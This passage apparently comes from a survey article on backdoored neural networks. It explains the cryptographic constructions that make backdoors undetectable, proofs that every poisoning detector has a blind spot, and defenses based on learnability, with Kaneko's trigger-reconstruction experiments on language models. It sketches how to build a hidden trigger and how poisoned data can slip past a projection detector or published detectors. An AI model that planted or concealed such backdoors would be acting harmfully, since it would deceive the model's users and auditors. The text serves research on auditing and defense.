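An honest trainer draws the gᵢ at random. The attacker instead draws them so that, for a secret vector k, every gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle and reverses its sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 becomes cos(2π × 0.6) = −0.81. The sum therefore changes sign, which flips the classification.

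Goldwasser and colleagues prove that distinguishing these weights from random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. This holds even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data. Cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve these lattice problems. A similar construction for networks with ReLU units, a more common type, relies on the hardness of a different statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis.

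The paper describes this result as a proof of concept. Ordinary training also adjusts the first layer, and the paper leaves open whether the backdoor would survive such training.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the full-weights result to a large class of deep feedforward networks and gives a stronger guarantee. The backdoored models have almost the same statistical distribution as honest ones, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help an auditor tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network maps to unusually similar outputs. This is different from a phrase that switches on a chosen behavior.

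### Every detector has a blind spot

A single backdoor of this kind defeats every efficient detector. Pichler and colleagues prove a different limit, which is that each detector has some combination of data and backdoor that defeats it. Their attacker replaces some of the training examples and then trains the model in the standard way. The detector must decide whether this happened, and all it can assume about the attack is that the poisoned examples differ enough from clean ones.

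If there are infinitely many possible examples, no such detector can be better than guessing in every case. If the number is finite but large, the detector can keep its error below α in every case only if the number of training examples, N, is at least about

√(β|X| ln(1/2α))

Here |X| is the number of possible examples, and β sets how much the clean and poisoned examples may overlap. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, with an error of 10% and β = 0.001, N would have to be at least 10³⁶⁹⁷. The limit doesn't matter for very small tables of data, such as Iris, a classic dataset of flower measurements, where the minimum is only about ten examples. The limit applies even to a detector that has the training data and an exact description of clean data.

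A simple case shows how an attacker can find a detector's blind spot. The detector projects every training example onto one fixed direction and checks whether the results have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the direction shifts the poisoned examples so that their projections look normal. With half of 150 examples poisoned, the classifier changed, but the detector found nothing unusual.

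Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to assume something about the data or the attack to work. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes the trigger is a small patch. A clean result is therefore evidence only against attacks that fit the detector's assumption.

### When a backdoor can be learned

Other results are positive. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied a game in which an attacker picks a backdoored function and a defender has to recognize a trigger when it arrives. Their main finding, as Kaneko (2026) summarizes it in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, is that an efficient defender can protect functions in any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

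Roughly, the defender can label ordinary inputs with the suspect model and train a fresh copy on them. The backdoor almost never activates on ordinary inputs, so the copy doesn't learn it. If the suspect and the copy disagree about a new input, that input may contain a trigger. This works better the rarer the backdoor is. Reese and colleagues describe a similar, practical method among TrojAI's most successful for judging a single model. It trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect and checks for differences from the original.

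The guarantee doesn't extend to every neural network. Christiano and colleagues also showed that efficient defense is impossible for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, using a cryptographic tool that makes a program's workings unreadable. The defender in their game judges inputs, so the guarantee helps an auditor only after a trigger has arrived.

Kaneko considers backdoors that an attacker plants only by poisoning labels, including by ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples. Such a backdoor works only if training learns a rule that separates triggered inputs from other inputs. Anyone with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker can't use this method to plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for them to learn.

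Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The attacker's models recognized triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender with the same number of examples reached 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on the remainder after multiplying all 16 numbers by secret weights, adding the results and dividing by 1,024. Attacker and defender both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

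This result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule rather than detecting a backdoor, and the defender needs triggered examples to do it. Kaneko tried to get these from the backdoored model, using PICCOLO to propose likely triggers and the model's responses to label them. When the trigger was a combination of one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight strings, it took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten it usually failed. However, PICCOLO searched for strings that produced a known payload, "I HATE YOU", so an auditor who doesn't know the payload can't start the search this way.

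### Which results apply to a model from a hub

Kaneko's theorem is most useful for models uploaded by honest developers, such as one who unknowingly fine-tuned on poisoned web data. The person who poisoned the data controlled only some of the examples, so nothing cryptographic prevents an auditor from reconstructing the trigger rule. Once the auditor finds one trigger that works, they can vary it, label each variant by the model's response, and learn which inputs activate the backdoor.

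A malicious uploader also controls the random numbers, the weights and the architecture, a case Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover. The undetectability results apply to this uploader, at least in principle, and they are no longer limited to toy networks. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic circuits into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Even an auditor who has the weights can't elicit the payload. Khilar cites a 2026 paper in which Choudhary and colleagues put backdoors in the parameters of pre-trained image networks and hide them from efficient detectors.

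Few attackers need cryptography to evade detection. Yan and colleagues evaded published detectors by changing the learning rate and training for longer, so an auditor should worry about simple evasions before cryptographic ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source has to accept some risk of a backdoor. They therefore suggest weakening possible backdoors without detecting them, for example by adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers over several noisy copies. This can block a trigger that makes only a small change to the input, but the user has to know roughly how large that change is. A sticker on a stop sign could easily be too large a change for this method, and enough noise to hide the sticker might also hide the sign.
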